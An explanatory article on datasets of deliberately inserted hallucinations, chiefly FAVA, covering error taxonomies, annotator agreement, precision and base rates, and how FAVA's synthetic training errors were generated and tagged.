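# FAVA and other datasets with inserted hallucinations: how typed errors are made and what they can show

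## What is an injected-error dataset, and why build one?

An injected-error dataset is a collection of texts into which researchers have written mistakes on purpose, keeping a record of each one. Take a correct sentence: "Lionel Andrés Messi was born on June 24, 1987." Change the day, and it becomes "Lionel Andrés Messi was born on June 12, 1987." Whoever made the change knows exactly which words are now wrong, so filling in the record takes no research:

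| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | Lionel Andrés Messi was born on June 12, 1987. |
| Span | 12 |
| Type | entity error |
| Correction | 24 |

The example comes from *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024), which introduced FAVA, the best-known project of this kind. The span is the exact text that is wrong, and the type is one entry in the dataset's taxonomy, or list of error types.

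Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false, and nobody can check all of it by hand. Researchers therefore build detectors, which are programs (often language models themselves) that read a text and mark its errors. Researchers need marked errors to train a detector and more to test it, and inserting errors into correct text supplies both in bulk. The original correct text is called the seed passage. The injector is whatever inserts the error, which can be a fixed rule, a person or another language model.

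### Two standards of correctness

A hallucination is a statement in model text that is false, or that the available evidence does not support. These two tests can give different results, because the first compares the statement with the facts and the second compares it with a particular source. A summary has to agree with the document it summarises. An answer to an open question such as "When was Messi born?" has no source document, so it has to agree with the facts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the word was first used for disagreement with a source and then, as models became more capable, also for disagreement with the facts.

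Mishra and colleagues use the world standard. In practice, a checker compares each statement with the web documents that a search algorithm ranks as most relevant to it. The evidence is therefore still text, but nobody has fixed it in advance.

A statement can be a hallucination by the source standard and still be acceptable by the world standard. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) used summaries of a travel company's customer-support conversations, one of which gave the total charge for a booking as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, add a piece of outside knowledge, and it wrote that this was roughly the cost of a new iPhone 14. That may well be true, but nothing in the customer's conversation supports it.

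Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) faced the same choice in *RAGTruth*, with answers that models wrote from supplied documents. They count a claim as hallucinated if the documents do not contain it, even if it may be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They also put an extra mark on claims that may be true, so that users with a looser standard can score them differently. A text can also follow its source faithfully and still be false because the source is false, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*.

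Anyone injecting errors has to decide beforehand whether an error is a false statement or one the source doesn't support. Changing Messi's birthday produces an error by either standard, but telling an injector to add something the source lacks can produce a true sentence labeled as an error. A detector that checks facts against the web would then be penalized for accepting that sentence.

### Natural, elicited and injected errors

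A natural error is one that a model makes on its own during an ordinary task and that someone labels afterwards. In one case from Niu and colleagues, a model answered a question about preparing for an ultrasound. The supplied passage recommended weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for a 3D scan and weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. The model confused the two ranges and gave weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures. An annotator marked the phrase as a conflict with the source.

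Elicited errors also come from the model itself, but researchers set up conditions to cause them. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) built the PsiloQA dataset this way in *When Models Lie, We Learn*. They had GPT-4o write questions from Wikipedia passages, then gave the questions to other models without the passages. Models often get hard factual questions wrong when they have to answer from memory. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and marked the discrepancies.

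Researchers inject errors into text that was correct. Jing and colleagues also had GPT-4o alter a fact in the booking summary above, and it changed the charge from $1,078.84 to $899.50.

Belikova and Rykov draw the same distinction but call the categories natural, semi-natural and synthetic. FAVA's training passages contain injected errors, while the errors in FavaBench, its separate test set, are natural. Belikova and Rykov, as well as Rykov and colleagues, classify FavaBench as synthetic data, but that description fits only the training set.

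### Reasons for injecting

Natural errors are the kind a detector will encounter in use, but annotating them is slow and expensive. Niu and colleagues hired annotators with relevant degrees at $25 an hour, had two of them read every response independently, and added a third review where the two differed considerably. Mishra and colleagues report that annotating one model response took about ten minutes and cost $3.50, while their injected training set of some 35,000 passages cost about $3,000 in model fees, or roughly nine cents a passage.

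Elicitation also saves money. Rykov and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's labelling at $535 and roughly estimate that human labelling of the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost $3,000. But a person or model still has to find the errors afterwards, and can miss some. On 100 English answers, GPT-4o's spans and the pooled human spans overlapped by 71% (the text both marked, divided by the text either marked).

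Annotators also read a lot of text that contains no hallucinations. On the 989 questions in RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model, gave 510 answers containing a hallucination and GPT-4 gave 48. At GPT-4's rate, annotators would have to read about 10,000 answers to collect 500 faulty ones. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts checked 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers against the papers and found 20 hallucinations.

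Natural errors are harder to collect from better models. *OptArgus* (2026), which studies mistakes in mathematical optimisation models written by AI, leaves GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of its natural test panel because they would have produced too few errors to annotate. Collections of natural errors therefore tend to draw more on weaker models.

Some types of error occur naturally much more often than others. In FavaBench, entity errors, such as a wrong birthday, make up 48.3% of the errors annotators found. Relation errors, such as a wrong verb or preposition between the right names, account for only 4.7% of ChatGPT's errors and 2.8% of those from the largest Llama 2 model tested. Training data made up of natural errors would therefore contain very few relation errors, whereas a builder who injects errors can include as many as they want.

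Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, give much the same reasons for choosing injection: natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable, different in every model and expensive to label, whereas the span and type of an inserted error are already known. They add that a builder can keep generating new test items, which helps when older ones have leaked into the tested models' training data. The labels are correct only if the injector followed its instructions, so they still need checking.

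The main worry is that the errors in the dataset reflect the method used to insert them. Niu and colleagues warn that artificial hallucinations, in which they count those provoked by trick prompts, can differ substantially from natural ones. Lin and colleagues, who inject errors into peer reviews one sentence at a time, concede that real mistakes may involve longer failures of reasoning that a local edit does not reproduce.

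Inserted errors can also carry construction artefacts, which are traces of the insertion that let a detector find the error without checking any facts. For example, if an injector tends to replace exact figures with round ones, a detector trained on its output could learn to flag round figures without using the evidence. It would do well on any test set from the same injector but might fail on all others.

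### Precision, recall and how common errors are

Three scores appear throughout this literature. Suppose a text has 100 sentences, 20 of which are wrong, and a detector flags 25 sentences, 15 of which are wrong.

- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: 15 of 25, or 0.60.
- **Recall** is the share of errors that the detector flags: 15 of 20, or 0.75.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.67. It is low whenever either one is low.

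The detector also flagged 10 of the 80 correct sentences, a false-alarm rate of 0.125. Recall describes what it does with wrong sentences and the false-alarm rate what it does with correct ones, so neither changes merely because errors become rarer. Precision does change. Write p for the share of items that are wrong, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Correct flags then make up p·r of all items and false alarms (1−p)·f, which gives the formula in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026):

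precision = p·r / (p·r + (1−p)·f)

Here is a detector with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, run on 1,000 items:

| Share wrong (p) | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 95 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 99 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The detector is the same in every row. This matters for injected data because the builder chooses p, the share of texts with errors, and often sets it to one half. Qiu and colleagues, for example, pair every altered text with its correct original. On a balanced set, even a program that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.67.

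The share of hallucinated words also varies among human-labelled sets. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) put several of them into a common format and found shares from 3% in RAGTruth's summaries to 46.6% in an older summarisation set. A detector trained on PsiloQA, where most answers contain an error, had an F1 of 0.556 on a question-answering set with 32.6% hallucinated words and 0.072 on one with 4.1%. The arithmetic above explains some of that fall. Huang and Lane also find that the detector flags too much where errors are rare, which they attribute to its training data.

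*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows how a checker's precision falls when fabricated citations are rarer. The benchmark consists of bibliography entries, and most of the bad ones are injected. On a split where a little over half the entries are bad, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 0.476 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, which gives a precision of about 0.92. If 2% of citations were bad, which Kim et al. consider realistic for conference submissions, precision would drop to about 0.16. That figure was the best among the 13 independent checkers they compared.

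Lin and colleagues trained a detector to find hallucinations in peer reviews, using only injected errors. Its precision was 0.90 on test reviews, half of which contained injected errors. On the 1,161 real reviews, it caught all 20 hallucinations but flagged 272 reviews, for a precision of 0.07.

Most of this drop comes from the rarity of errors, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from about 0.10 to 0.22. If that rate had not changed, precision would have been around 0.15. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model using only a prompt, caught 17 of the 20 errors with three false alarms. It missed more errors than the trained detector did, but its precision was 0.85.

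## What types of error do the taxonomies distinguish?

FAVA's taxonomy has six types of error. Mishra and colleagues tried it out in a pilot annotation with nine language-processing experts. Entity, relation and contradictory sentence errors contradict the evidence, while the evidence does not confirm invented, subjective and unverifiable statements. The examples below are about the footballer Lionel Messi, who joined the French club Paris Saint-Germain (PSG) in 2021.

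| Type | What is wrong | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | A name, date, place or other noun | Messi was born on June 12, 1987. | Replacing the noun makes the sentence true. |
| Relation | The verb, preposition or adjective that connects things | Messi acquired PSG. | Correcting the connection makes the sentence true. |
| Contradictory sentence | The whole statement | Messi was never captain of Argentina. | No change to a single phrase repairs it. |
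| Invented | It describes something that does not exist | Messi is known for his famous airplane kick. | A checker can establish that the thing does not exist. |
| Subjective | It is an opinion about something real | Messi is the best soccer player in the world. | There is no fact to check. |
| Unverifiable | It is a factual claim without evidence either way | When free, Messi enjoys singing songs for his family. | A search neither supports nor contradicts it. |

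Entity and relation errors usually cover one to three words, and a checker can fix them by replacing those words. Errors of the other types can take up a whole sentence, and a checker fixes them by deleting the text. Characters from novels and films do not count as "invented" errors.

### Where the types overlap

Invented and unverifiable statements look alike to someone searching the web, because the search finds no support for either. Mishra and colleagues call a statement invented only if a checker can verify that the thing at its centre does not exist. This test works well where complete records exist. One of their sample passages credits a novel with inspiring a Broadway musical that won six Tony Awards, and anyone can look through the list of Tony winners. The test is less reliable for the "Mis Ainak Cricket Ground" in Logar, Afghanistan, which a FavaBench annotator marked as invented,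 because a small sports ground could easily exist without a web page. For unverifiable statements, annotators were instructed to list the top ten pages they had looked through.

*FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025) adapts FAVA's method to financial documents and merges invented, subjective and unverifiable statements into one type. It argues that these categories are themselves subjective and lack clear linguistic criteria.

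A small edit can repair a sentence with an entity error but not a contradictory sentence. FAVA's own example of a contradictory sentence, "Messi was never captain of Argentina", doesn't fit this distinction, because removing "never" makes it true. It could equally be called a relation error, since the definitions that Mishra and colleagues gave to models describe relation errors as often the opposite of the truth. FavaBench's annotators also applied the contradictory label to parts of sentences. In a passage about Sebastian Barry's novel *A Long Long Way*, they marked only the phrase saying that its awards included the 2005 Dublin Literary Award. *HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025) found that GPT-4o often mistook sentence errors for entity errors, even with the original sentence beside the altered one.

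Whether an opinion counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Mishra and colleagues include opinions because their definition covers unverified statements as well as false ones, and no document could settle, for example, who the best soccer player in the world is. They tell models that such sentences do not belong in the text. Lin and colleagues exclude opinions because a peer review is supposed to contain judgements. Abdaljalil and colleagues told their annotators to label opinions as containing no error. TofuEval, a dataset of dialogue summaries that Belikova and Rykov describe, falls in between, with an error type for opinions stated as fact.

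Some statements are hard to place even with a rule. One FavaBench response includes the claim that people generally regard JetBlue as the most luxurious airline flying within the continental United States. The annotator marked this claim as subjective, although a survey could test it. The choice of rule also affects scores. A detector that ignores opinions, as Lin and colleagues would want, will miss the subjective errors in FavaBench, which make up 9.9% of ChatGPT's errors.

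The frequency of each error type in FavaBench is also unclear. The main text of Mishra and colleagues' paper puts entity errors at 48.3%, while an appendix puts them at 28.4%. For unverifiable statements, the main text gives 6.3% to 9.6%, depending on the model, while the appendix gives 40.3%. The paper does not explain these differences.

### How the types developed

FAVA's types come partly from research on summaries, where a checker has the source document. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the document does not contain.

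One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and that his main rival was likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan. A model's summary called Khan a former London mayor. This error is intrinsic, because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but never says that he had held it. Another summary named the candidate Nigel Goldsmith. This error is extrinsic, because the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

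Extrinsic material can be true. The BBC's own summary of this article, for example, dated the election to 2016, a year that the article does not mention. Three annotators unanimously found extrinsic material in 73.1% of the summaries written by BBC journalists. But Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous.

The two terms have since acquired another meaning. Belikova and Rykov report that FaithBench, a later summarisation benchmark, uses "intrinsic" for contradictions of the source and "extrinsic" for unsupported additions. The name "Nigel Goldsmith" contradicts the article but comes from outside it, so it is extrinsic as Maynez and colleagues use the word but would be intrinsic in FaithBench.

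*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) instead classifies errors by which part of a statement is wrong. It draws on frame semantics, a linguistic theory that describes an event as a predicate (usually a verb) with participants and circumstances. The FRANK dataset has seven error types in three families.

They illustrate all seven error types with one source text. It says that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014, and that scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA before they could show successful trials. It also says that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, but that scientists do not expect one to be ready before the end of the year.

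| Family | Type | Erroneous summary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic frame | Predicate | The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019. |
| Semantic frame | Entity | The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019. |
| Semantic frame | Circumstance | The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014. |
| Discourse | Coreference | "They" expect no COVID-19 vaccine this year, with no earlier mention of who "they" are. |
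| Discourse | Discourse link | Scientists show successful trials and then sequence the DNA. |
| Verifiability | Out of article | China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Verifiability | Grammar | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

Seven types covered almost all the errors in the summaries, and only about 1% fell under "other". The mix depended heavily on the kind of summary. In the longer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, entity and coreference errors were the most common. The BBC summaries were one sentence long, so they had no discourse errors, and out-of-article and entity errors were the most common.

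Mishra and colleagues also name *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) as an inspiration. Its annotators compared simplified sentences with the originals and recorded what had been inserted, deleted or substituted. For example, changing "100 cats and 200 dogs" to "200 cats and 200 dogs" is a substitution. They also graded severity, mostly by whether the main idea was preserved.

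Two of FRANK's three authors later worked on FAVA. FRANK's predicate errors roughly correspond to FAVA's relation errors. Wrong dates are circumstance errors in FRANK but entity errors in FAVA. FAVA has no equivalent of FRANK's discourse and grammar types. It also has no source document to compare the text with, so it replaces FRANK's out-of-article type with invented, subjective and unverifiable statements.

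### Which types an injector can guarantee

An entity or relation error is one that can be corrected by reversing a single edit, so the edit supplies the label. For example, Messi has only one birthday, so any other date given for it is false.

Even swapping one entity for another can leave a sentence true, because more than one entity may fit. For example, changing "Messi played for Barcelona" to "Messi played for PSG" produces another true sentence. Dataset builders can avoid most such cases by changing only facts that have a single correct value.

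Contradictory sentences are somewhat harder because the injector has to write a new claim, but the builder can compare it with the seed passage. If the passage is true and contradicts the claim, the claim is false.

A statement is unverifiable if the pages that a search returns neither confirm nor contradict it. An injector can write "When free, Messi enjoys singing songs for his family", but that doesn't show that Messi never told an interviewer about singing at home. The label can also go out of date, since he might give such an interview next year. Invented statements raise a similar problem, because a name that the injector makes up may already belong to something real, so both labels are guesses until someone searches.

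These labels are easier to guarantee when the evidence is a single fixed document. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, the injector added that a company had mainly used the proceeds of a bond to fund confidential environmental initiatives. A checker can confirm that this is unverifiable by reading only the document that comes with the question. If the same sentence appeared in FAVA, the checker would have to search the web.

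Subjective statements need no particular edit or search because their wording alone makes them opinions, but they may not sound like something a model would write. In Mishra and colleagues' pilot studies, ChatGPT could insert simple types such as entity errors but struggled to make subtler ones plausible.

### Later taxonomies and FAVA's omissions

Later lists differ greatly in length. HalluVerse25 keeps only FAVA's entity, relation and sentence errors, while Lin and colleagues divided nine broad categories into a tree of 265 nodes. The finest divisions also serve as instructions for the injector. Language models proposed the divisions, and experts then checked those that overlapped. Lin and colleagues caution that the result reflects how the models classify errors and is not a definitive standard. A longer list makes the injector's instructions more precise, but annotators can disagree about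 more of the boundaries between types.

Other changes suit a particular subject. Tan and colleagues added numerical and temporal errors because financial answers are full of amounts and reporting periods.

Mishra and colleagues leave out errors of common sense, logic and numerical reasoning. A wrong number can still be an entity error if someone can look up the right one, as with Messi's birthday. But if a model correctly reports three amounts of $342.9 million, $78.5 million and $154.8 million, then gives their total as $586.2 million instead of $576.2 million, the mistake is in the addition and falls outside FAVA's scope. Tan and colleagues' numerical type covers this error, and Lin and colleagues have a category for reasoning errors.

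FAVA also has no type for omissions, which leave no words to mark. Devaraj and colleagues describe a licence that lets people add cover texts to a list in the modified version of a document. The simplified sentence dropped the words "in the Modified Version", so it appeared to allow additions to the original too. Omissions are common in simplified text. They found that 42.9% of the test sentences had lost the main idea through deletion in news stories that professionals had rewritten for the lowest reading level.

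FAVA also has no obvious category for errors in how sentences fit together. For example, a text can describe every event correctly but put the events in the wrong order. FRANK would record this as a discourse-link error.

### How well annotators agree

Two people annotated each FavaBench response. Mishra and colleagues report 75.1% agreement on which sentences contain an error and 60.3% on the exact type. They describe these figures as Cohen's kappa, but kappa is not a percentage of agreement. It corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

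κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each applied labels at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The two readings imply very different levels of agreement. Suppose that each annotator marks 20% of sentences as wrong. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of sentences. If 75.1% is plain agreement, kappa is only (0.751 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.22. If kappa is 0.751, the annotators agreed on about 92% of sentences. The percentage signs suggest plain agreement, but the paper does not confirm this. It also does not say whether sentences that both annotators left unmarked count towards the 60.3%.

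Pagnoni and colleagues report both kinds of measure for FRANK, where three people annotated each of 4,942 sentences:

| Question | Kappa | Average share of annotators in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence factual? | 0.58 | 91% |
| Which type of error is it? (sentences that all three marked as wrong) | 0.39 | 73.9% |

The percentages overstate how much the annotators agreed. With three annotators, a two-to-one split already puts 67% of them in the majority, so a figure of 73.9% is compatible with a great deal of disagreement about types.

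Text simplification gives a more extreme case. In Devaraj and colleagues' data, at least two of three annotators chose the same substitution grade for 95% of sentence pairs, but Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was only 0.200. Most pairs contained no substitution, so the annotators could agree on most of them without agreeing much about the rest.

Abdaljalil and colleagues report higher kappas, from 0.72 to 0.81 depending on the language. Their annotators had an easier task because they chose from only three types (plus "no error") and saw the original sentence beside the altered one. FavaBench's annotators had six types and had to find the errors themselves.

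Annotators agree fairly well on whether a sentence is wrong, but less well on the type of error. When a detector finds an error in FavaBench but assigns it a different type from the label, one of the annotators may have chosen that same type.

### Comparing types across datasets

The same term can mean different things in different taxonomies. The table below applies four sets of definitions to examples about Messi from FAVA. For the datasets that need a source, the table uses a hypothetical one that gives his correct birthday and includes the fact that PSG acquired him, but does not mention singing or rank him against other players.

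| Statement | FAVA | FRANK | HalluVerse25 | FRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messi was born on June 12, 1987. | entity | circumstance | entity | temporal |
| Messi acquired PSG. | relation | entity | relation | relation |
| Messi enjoys singing songs for his family. | unverifiable | out of article | no matching type | unverifiable |
| Messi is the best soccer player in the world. | subjective | out of article | no error | unverifiable |

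In the second row, Messi and PSG have swapped roles, which Pagnoni and colleagues count as an entity error. FAVA's entity errors therefore fall under both the entity and circumstance types in FRANK, while FRANK's entity errors fall under both the entity and relation types in FAVA, so matching type names can't convert one taxonomy into the other.

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) attempts such a conversion, mapping the labels of four datasets onto a common list. The list mainly separates errors by whether they are intrinsic or extrinsic and whether they affect a noun phrase or a predicate. After conversion, the shares of each error type differed dramatically between FRANK and the dataset from Maynez and colleagues, even though both include the same model-written summaries of BBC articles.

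Part of the trouble was that the conversion treated all of FRANK's out-of-article errors as extrinsic noun phrase errors, but some involved predicates. FRANK's entity errors were also a mixture of intrinsic and extrinsic ones.

When converting FRANK's labels, *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries* (2024) puts out-of-article errors in their own category, for additions, whereas the 2022 conversion groups them with entity errors. The two conversions therefore give different counts of FRANK's entity errors.

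Taxonomies also differ in how they classify an error that fits more than one type. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) separates topic errors from truthfulness errors, and classifies a statement that is both off-topic and false as a topic error, so a count of its truthfulness errors will leave out some false statements.

Scores for "entity errors" on two datasets may therefore measure how well detectors find different things. Comparing how often detectors find a wrong sentence of any type is safer, although even that depends on whether the datasets count opinions as errors. Comparing types properly requires relabeling the same texts under one set of definitions.

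## How were FAVA's training errors made?

Language models wrote nearly all of the FAVA training set. Mishra and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite passages from Wikipedia, had ChatGPT and GPT-4 put errors into the rewritten versions, and used a program to turn the results into 35,074 training examples. Each example has three parts:

- **C**, the references: five paragraphs from Wikipedia
- **y**, a text with errors in it
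- **y\***, the same text with every error tagged and, where possible, corrected

The FAVA model reads C and y, and learns to write y\*.

### Writing the seed passages

The pipeline starts with a randomly chosen Wikipedia passage, which stays in the example as a reference. Researchers call it the gold passage because they take it to be correct. Chatbot answers don't read much like an encyclopaedia, so ChatGPT rewrites the passage in a randomly chosen genre, such as a blog post, speech, brochure or text message. The prompt asks for three to six sentences and forbids new information. The rewritten version is called the seed passage.

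ChatGPT did not always keep to the prompt. Mishra and colleagues print a sample brochure that calls a family of fungi "a wonder to behold" and a sample text message about the novel *Ashes and Diamonds* that ends with "Sounds intense!" FAVA's own taxonomy would class both remarks as subjective errors, but the pipeline leaves them untagged because it treats the seed passage as correct. A detector trained on such passages therefore has to mark some opinions and ignore others. Any factual mistake ChatGPT made while rewriting would also enter the training set as correct text.

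Another 5,000 examples are pairs of questions and answers, whose source differs between the two versions of the paper. In the conference version, the researchers sampled them from Natural Questions, a Google dataset of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. In the preprint, ChatGPT wrote them from Wikipedia articles, with two pairs from Natural Questions as a guide. The counts fit the preprint better, because the researchers report in the conference version that they sampled 35,074 articles, which is enough for every example in the dataset, including the 5,000 pairs.

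### Inserting errors one at a time

Each request gave a model the passage, an instruction to insert one type of error and a few worked examples. The next request used the altered passage, and the model had to add a new error while keeping the old ones. ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 model from March 2023) inserted the entity, relation, contradictory and subjective errors, and GPT-4 inserted the invented and unverifiable ones.

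The injector also tags its own changes. When it replaces a phrase, it puts a `delete` tag around the old wording and a `mark` tag around the new, inside a tag that names the type. The project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *FAVA* reproduces, show a passage in which Messi has become an American soccer player:

`The <entity><delete>Argentine</delete><mark>American</mark></entity> soccer player`

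A sentence that the injector adds from nothing needs only the tag for its type.

One of the paper's sample passages is about *Solvalou*, a Japanese arcade shooting game. The seed passage has the tone of an advertisement. It mentions a digital re-release for Nintendo's Wii in 2009 and a version for the 3DO console that never reached the market. The injectors made three changes:

| Type | Tagged text |
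|---|---|
| Invented | `<invented>The game won the Shooting Star Award in 2020 for its innovative concept.</invented>` |
| Entity | `3DO Interactive <entity><delete>Multiplayer</delete><mark>Singleplayer</mark></entity>` |
| Subjective | `<subjective>The game is a masterpiece that revolutionized the arcade industry …</subjective>` |

The entity error is not very convincing. "3DO Interactive Multiplayer" is the console's full name, so replacing "Multiplayer" with "Singleplayer" renames the product as if the word described a way of playing. Anyone who knows the console can find this error without the references. It also fits the definition of an invented error, since no "3DO Interactive Singleplayer" exists. GPT-4 made up the award, and no step in the pipeline searches for a real award of that name.

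The error in a sample about the knapsack problem is subtler. This mathematical problem is to choose the items with the highest total value that stay within a weight limit. The injector changed "value" to "weight", which leaves a sensible sentence about a slightly different problem. A detector can catch the error only if it has learned the definition or can look it up.

Asking for one type at a time lets the builders control the mix. But GPT-4 wrote every invented and unverifiable statement and ChatGPT wrote the other types, so a detector could learn to tell an unverifiable statement from a subjective one partly by the writing model's style. If so, its ability to distinguish types would be partly a construction artefact, and could disappear on text by any other model.

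### Turning tagged passages into training examples

A program then makes the input and the target from the same tagged passage. For the input, it removes the tags along with the original wording inside `delete`. For the target, it swaps the two inner tags, because the injector deleted the right word and the detector has to delete the wrong one. Applied to *Solvalou*, the procedure gives:

```
Injector's output:
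3DO Interactive <entity><delete>Multiplayer</delete><mark>Singleplayer</mark></entity>

Input (y):
3DO Interactive Singleplayer

Target (y*):
3DO Interactive <entity><mark>Multiplayer</mark><delete>Singleplayer</delete></entity>
```

The award and the "masterpiece" sentence appear in the input as ordinary text. In the target they keep their type tags, which mark them for the user to remove.

Mishra and colleagues discarded passages in which the injector had broken the editing rules, for instance by changing something without tagging it. A program can find such a change by undoing all the tagged edits and comparing the result with the seed passage. This kind of filter catches edits that were recorded incorrectly, but it can't show whether a correctly tagged "error" is false.

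The last step adds evidence. Contriever, a search model that ranks passages by closeness in meaning, finds four more relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and the program shuffles them with the gold passage. Without shuffling, the detector could learn to rely only on the reference in a particular position. When someone uses the finished model, Contriever supplies all five references.

### How many errors, and of which types

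The Wikipedia passages contain 3.1 errors on average and the question-answer pairs 1.4. In total, there are roughly 100,000 errors, which cost about $3,000 in fees, or three cents each. Since the prompt asked for seed passages of three to six sentences, a typical passage has an error every one or two sentences.

| Type | Injector | Share of training errors | Share of ChatGPT's errors in FavaBench |
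|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | ChatGPT | 21.2% | 42.7% |
| Relation | ChatGPT | 19.9% | 4.7% |
| Contradictory | ChatGPT | 15.3% | 18.9% |
| Invented | GPT-4 | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Subjective | ChatGPT | 14.1% | 9.9% |
| Unverifiable | GPT-4 | 14.9% | 9.6% |

Error types are spread much more evenly in FAVA's training data than in ChatGPT's own answers. Relation errors are about four times as common in the training data, and entity errors are half as common. This may lead the detector to predict rare types too often.

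The pipeline has no step that leaves a passage free of errors, yet about 40% of ChatGPT's responses in FavaBench contain no hallucination. A detector trained only on faulty passages might make unnecessary changes to correct ones. Users of FAVA's public demo on Hugging Face flagged some changes like this. The model replaced "apples" with "oranges" when given "I like apples and bananas" and no reference. It also changed the one-word text "cat" to "dog".

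These are anecdotes, because users chose what to flag and many inputs were single words or nonsense, unlike anything in the training data. Some flags are also doubtful. One user reported a wrong detection when the model rejected a sentence that dated the founding of the Republic of China to 1930, but it was founded in 1912.

More data would probably have helped. Mishra and colleagues trained versions of the model on 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples, and detection improved up to the largest size. They stopped there because they had reached their initial budget.

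### Training the FAVA model

The starting point was Llama2-Chat 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters. It did slightly better than the version of Llama 2 without chat training. The researchers trained it with the standard objective for language models, which is to make each next token (a word or piece of a word) of the target as probable as possible:

loss = −Σₜ log P(y\*ₜ | C, y, y\*₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎)

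The model predicts each token of the target from the references, the faulty text and the target's earlier tokens. Most of the target is a copy of the input, so the hard decisions come at the few points where a tag might open. Correct text matters too, because every sentence left untagged in the target trains the model to leave similar sentences alone.

The training run was small by current standards, with two passes over the data in batches of 128 (about 550 updates) on four A40 GPUs. The learning rate was 0.00002, and the references, text and correction together had to fit within the maximum length of 2,048 tokens.

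FAVA's Hugging Face page, *fava model*, gives a prompt for finding all the errors in a text "using the information in the references provided". *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), a dataset of hallucinations about scientific papers that uses FAVA as a baseline, accordingly classes it as a reference-based detector.

### What the check on 50 passages establishes

Mishra and colleagues had people rate 50 generated examples for validity and quality. They included quality because earlier datasets made by swapping entities often contained edits so unrealistic that a strong model could easily spot them. On each criterion, a passage scored 2 if all its inserted errors met it, 1 if at least half did, and 0 otherwise. For comparison, the raters also scored passages into which a model had inserted all the errors in one pass.

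Inserting errors one at a time scored 1.66 for validity and 1.36 for realism. Inserting them in one pass scored 1.1 and 0.9. The scale is coarse, but the averages still put limits on how many errors passed:

| Method and criterion | Average score | Passages where every error passed | Errors that passed, average per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, validity | 1.66 | 66–83% | at least 83% |
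| One at a time, realism | 1.36 | 36–68% | at least 68% |
| One pass, validity | 1.1 | 10–55% | at least 55% |
| One pass, realism | 0.9 | 0–45% | at least 45% |

In the first row, if no passage scored 0, then 66% must have scored 2 and 34% scored 1. If no passage scored 1, then 83% scored 2 and 17% scored 0. Any other combination falls between these two. The last column is half the average score, because a score of 1 guarantees that half the errors passed and a score of 0 doesn't guarantee that any did.

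So in 17% to 34% of the passages, at least one inserted error was invalid. If the sample is typical, up to about 17,000 of the 100,000 errors in the training set could be invalid. A detector can still learn from data with that much noise, but the noise is a good reason to check the passages before using them as a test set.

The advantage of inserting errors one at a time looks real. If each method had 50 passages, chance alone would be unlikely to produce gaps of 0.56 and 0.46. But the comparison is between two sets of data. Someone would have to train one detector on each set to find out how much the higher-scoring data improves detection.

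An overall average also doesn't show how validity differs between error types. Nearly all the entity errors could be valid while far fewer of the unverifiable statements are. Such a gap would be expected, because it is harder to guarantee that a statement is unverifiable than that an entity is wrong.

Errors that look realistic to a human reader can also contain artefacts, because a person who rates passages one by one can't see a pattern that runs through 30,000 of them. For example, two of the invented statements that Mishra and colleagues print involve prizes, the Shooting Star Award and a musical's six Tony Awards. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but if GPT-4 often mentioned prizes when told to invent something, a detector could learn to flag mentions of prizes in general.

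### References that always contain the answer

The gold passage is always among the five references, and ChatGPT was prompted to write the seed passage from it alone. Apart from ChatGPT's mistakes, the references given to the detector therefore support every correct statement in training, and any unsupported statement comes from an injector. A detector can do well in training by marking anything the references don't contain as an error.

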